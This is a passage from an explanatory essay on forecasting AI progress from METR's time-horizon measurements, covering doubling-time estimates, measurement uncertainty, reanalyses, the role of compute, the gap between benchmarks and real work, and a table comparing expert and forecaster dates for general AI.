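| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Doubling every 196 days means growing 3.6-fold a year, and doubling every 89 days means growing 17-fold. The result also depends on the choice of tasks. For models released since 2023, the new set of tasks shortened the doubling time by a fifth, mainly because it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

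The newest measurements are the least certain. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein describing the measurement as "extremely noisy".

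Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 60% range of 15 to 40 hours. By March she thought this much too low (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). It will be hard to tell how far off she was, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached that limit by May. METR also corrected its modelling in March, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In June it published three incompatible values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and said they were not robust.

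Some forecasters now estimate horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Epoch AI's recent trend of 14 points a year would then mean a doubling every 4.3 months. This estimate assumes the relationship still holds for models whose horizons nobody can measure well.

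Two reanalyses checked the human times on which the scale depends. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

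Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, so some of the fast growth in horizons since 2023 may have come from moving through this easier range.

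### From a five-hour task to a one-month task

The crossing-date formula works for time horizons as well as for hardware. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes in METR's January table. Kwa and colleagues count a month of work as 167 hours, which is 31 times as long, or five doublings. The horizon would reach a month in the summer of 2028 if each doubling takes 196 days (980 days in total), or in February 2027 if each takes 89 days (445 days in total).

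An 80% success rate requires another fivefold increase, or 2.3 more doublings, which moves the two dates to autumn 2029 and September 2027. The March correction adds two months at most. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues expected one-month horizons at 50% success between late 2028 and early 2031. The slower calculation here gives a slightly earlier date because Opus 4.5 was above the old trend.

The choice of a month is a judgment, as was the choice of a biological anchor. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complained that readers took the 2025 study to mean that AI would be able to replace most workers within five years, though the study provides little evidence about such AI.

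The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses a longer target. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead lowered the horizon they thought AI would need to automate coding, from three years to one. That removed 1.6 doublings, or six to seven months at the doubling time they give of 4 to 4.5 months. Nobody can check either figure until AI has automated coding. METR's tasks also involve no cooperation with anyone else, so it is hard to say what a horizon of one or three years would mean in practice.

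### Is hardware behind the trend?

Forecasters who use measured time horizons don't have to estimate the brain's computing speed, the most disputed number in the older forecasts, for which Carlsmith's plausible range covered four orders of magnitude. They also don't have to assume that a certain amount of training will produce a certain ability. But they still don't know why the trend has held, so they can't tell when it will stop.

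Growth in computing power is probably a large part of the reason AI time horizons have grown. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fitted training compute and METR's 80% horizon by the same method and found that compute doubled every 5.3 months and the horizon every 6.8 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that 46% of the growth in horizons came from better algorithms and the rest from more computing power.

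Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that even algorithmic progress depends on computing power, because spending on compute also produces better algorithms. In their model, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, so it slows when compute growth does. Using OpenAI's projection of its computing power, they find that one-month horizons at 80% reliability arrive seven years later than a straight extrapolation predicts. If they are right, forecasters who extrapolate time horizons still have to predict hardware budgets, as earlier forecasters did.

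Their model rules out AI speeding up its own development without more computing power. In November 2026, METR published some evidence that AI is already contributing to faster progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's review of internal data at Anthropic, which found that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

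Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), by a writer who works at OpenAI, reports that some sceptics think Anthropic's progress comes from spending on computing power, which has grown even faster. Naam adds that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that rising spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding is a reason to take the shorter doubling times seriously, but not to assume that they will keep shrinking.

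Growth could also level off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits METR's data with an S-curve:

horizon = γ × σ(δ1 × release date + δ2)

The function σ rises from 0 to 1, so γ is the ceiling. As with Modis's milestones, such a curve is hard to tell from an exponential until growth slows. Opus 4.6 had twice the estimated horizon of GPT-5.2, a model two months older. This is weak evidence against a slowdown in early 2026, because the measurement was so noisy.

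### Clean tests and messy work

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, and that its tasks are too artificial to show how well AI does real work. A program scores every task, few tasks limit resources, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. Kwa and colleagues had acknowledged these differences from real work. They scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" and found that models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy ones.

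METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in its software as the people who maintained it. A model's time horizon can therefore be several doublings longer when measured against contractors than against experienced staff.

*How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original set had only 14 tasks that take humans roughly 1.5 to 3.5 hours, and many of them were cybersecurity contests. A developer could therefore lengthen its model's time horizon by training it on such contests. METR has since added long tasks, which should make this harder, but the human completion times for most of the new tasks are estimates.

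Naam compared the benchmark with data on how AI companies use their own models. He estimates that the models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from the capabilities index are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. A constant 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by five doublings, or about 20 months at four months each. Naam thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict.

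OpenAI's results for longer tasks look better. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, its agents' success rates on research tasks changed as follows:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks of two to four hours. So at success rates of about a quarter to a third, the length of task they could complete more than doubled in seven months. Naam is probably right that reliable work is improving more slowly, but these figures don't show a general stall. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to the agents.

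The success rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, and a single horizon averages over these differences.

METR has begun to test work that is harder to score, and published its latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train AI by trial and error where a program can check the answer, so coding may keep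 improving faster than judgment.

### Faster and slower forecasts

The AI Futures Project's original scenario has already proved too fast. According to Naam, it had AI completing, by late 2026, tasks that take people months, measured on a scale like METR's. He also cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful models can complete tasks that take people 30 to 40 hours. That is about a fifth of a working month.

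The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation from METR's report on Anthropic puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people, less than a year away. A simple model from METR puts the automation of 99% of AI research and development later, in about 2032.

Surveys of experts and forecasters produce a wider range of dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus, a forecasting website, asks about two kinds of AI, each defined by a list of tests. Its "weakly general" AI must do well at tests such as school mathematics and an old video game, while its "first general AI system" must also control a robot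 that can assemble a model car.

| Forecaster | Made | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | March 2025 | Month-long software tasks, half the time | late 2028 to early 2031 |
| METR, simple model | early 2026 | 99% of AI research automated | about 2032 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
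| Institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | General AI, demanding definition | 2047 |
| Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | General AI, demanding definition | 2050 |

The institute's two medians assume that such AI arrives before 2100, and the experts put the chance of that at 80%. Their answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance that it arrives by 2050.

Much of the disagreement comes from the definitions. An AI that succeeds at half of month-long programming tasks could still be worse than a good lawyer or manager, particularly at work that nobody can score automatically. But if such an AI arrived in 2028, the experts' median forecast would put the remaining occupations another 22 years away. Anyone who accepts both dates must expect either that progress will slow sharply or that the other skills will prove far harder for AI than coding.
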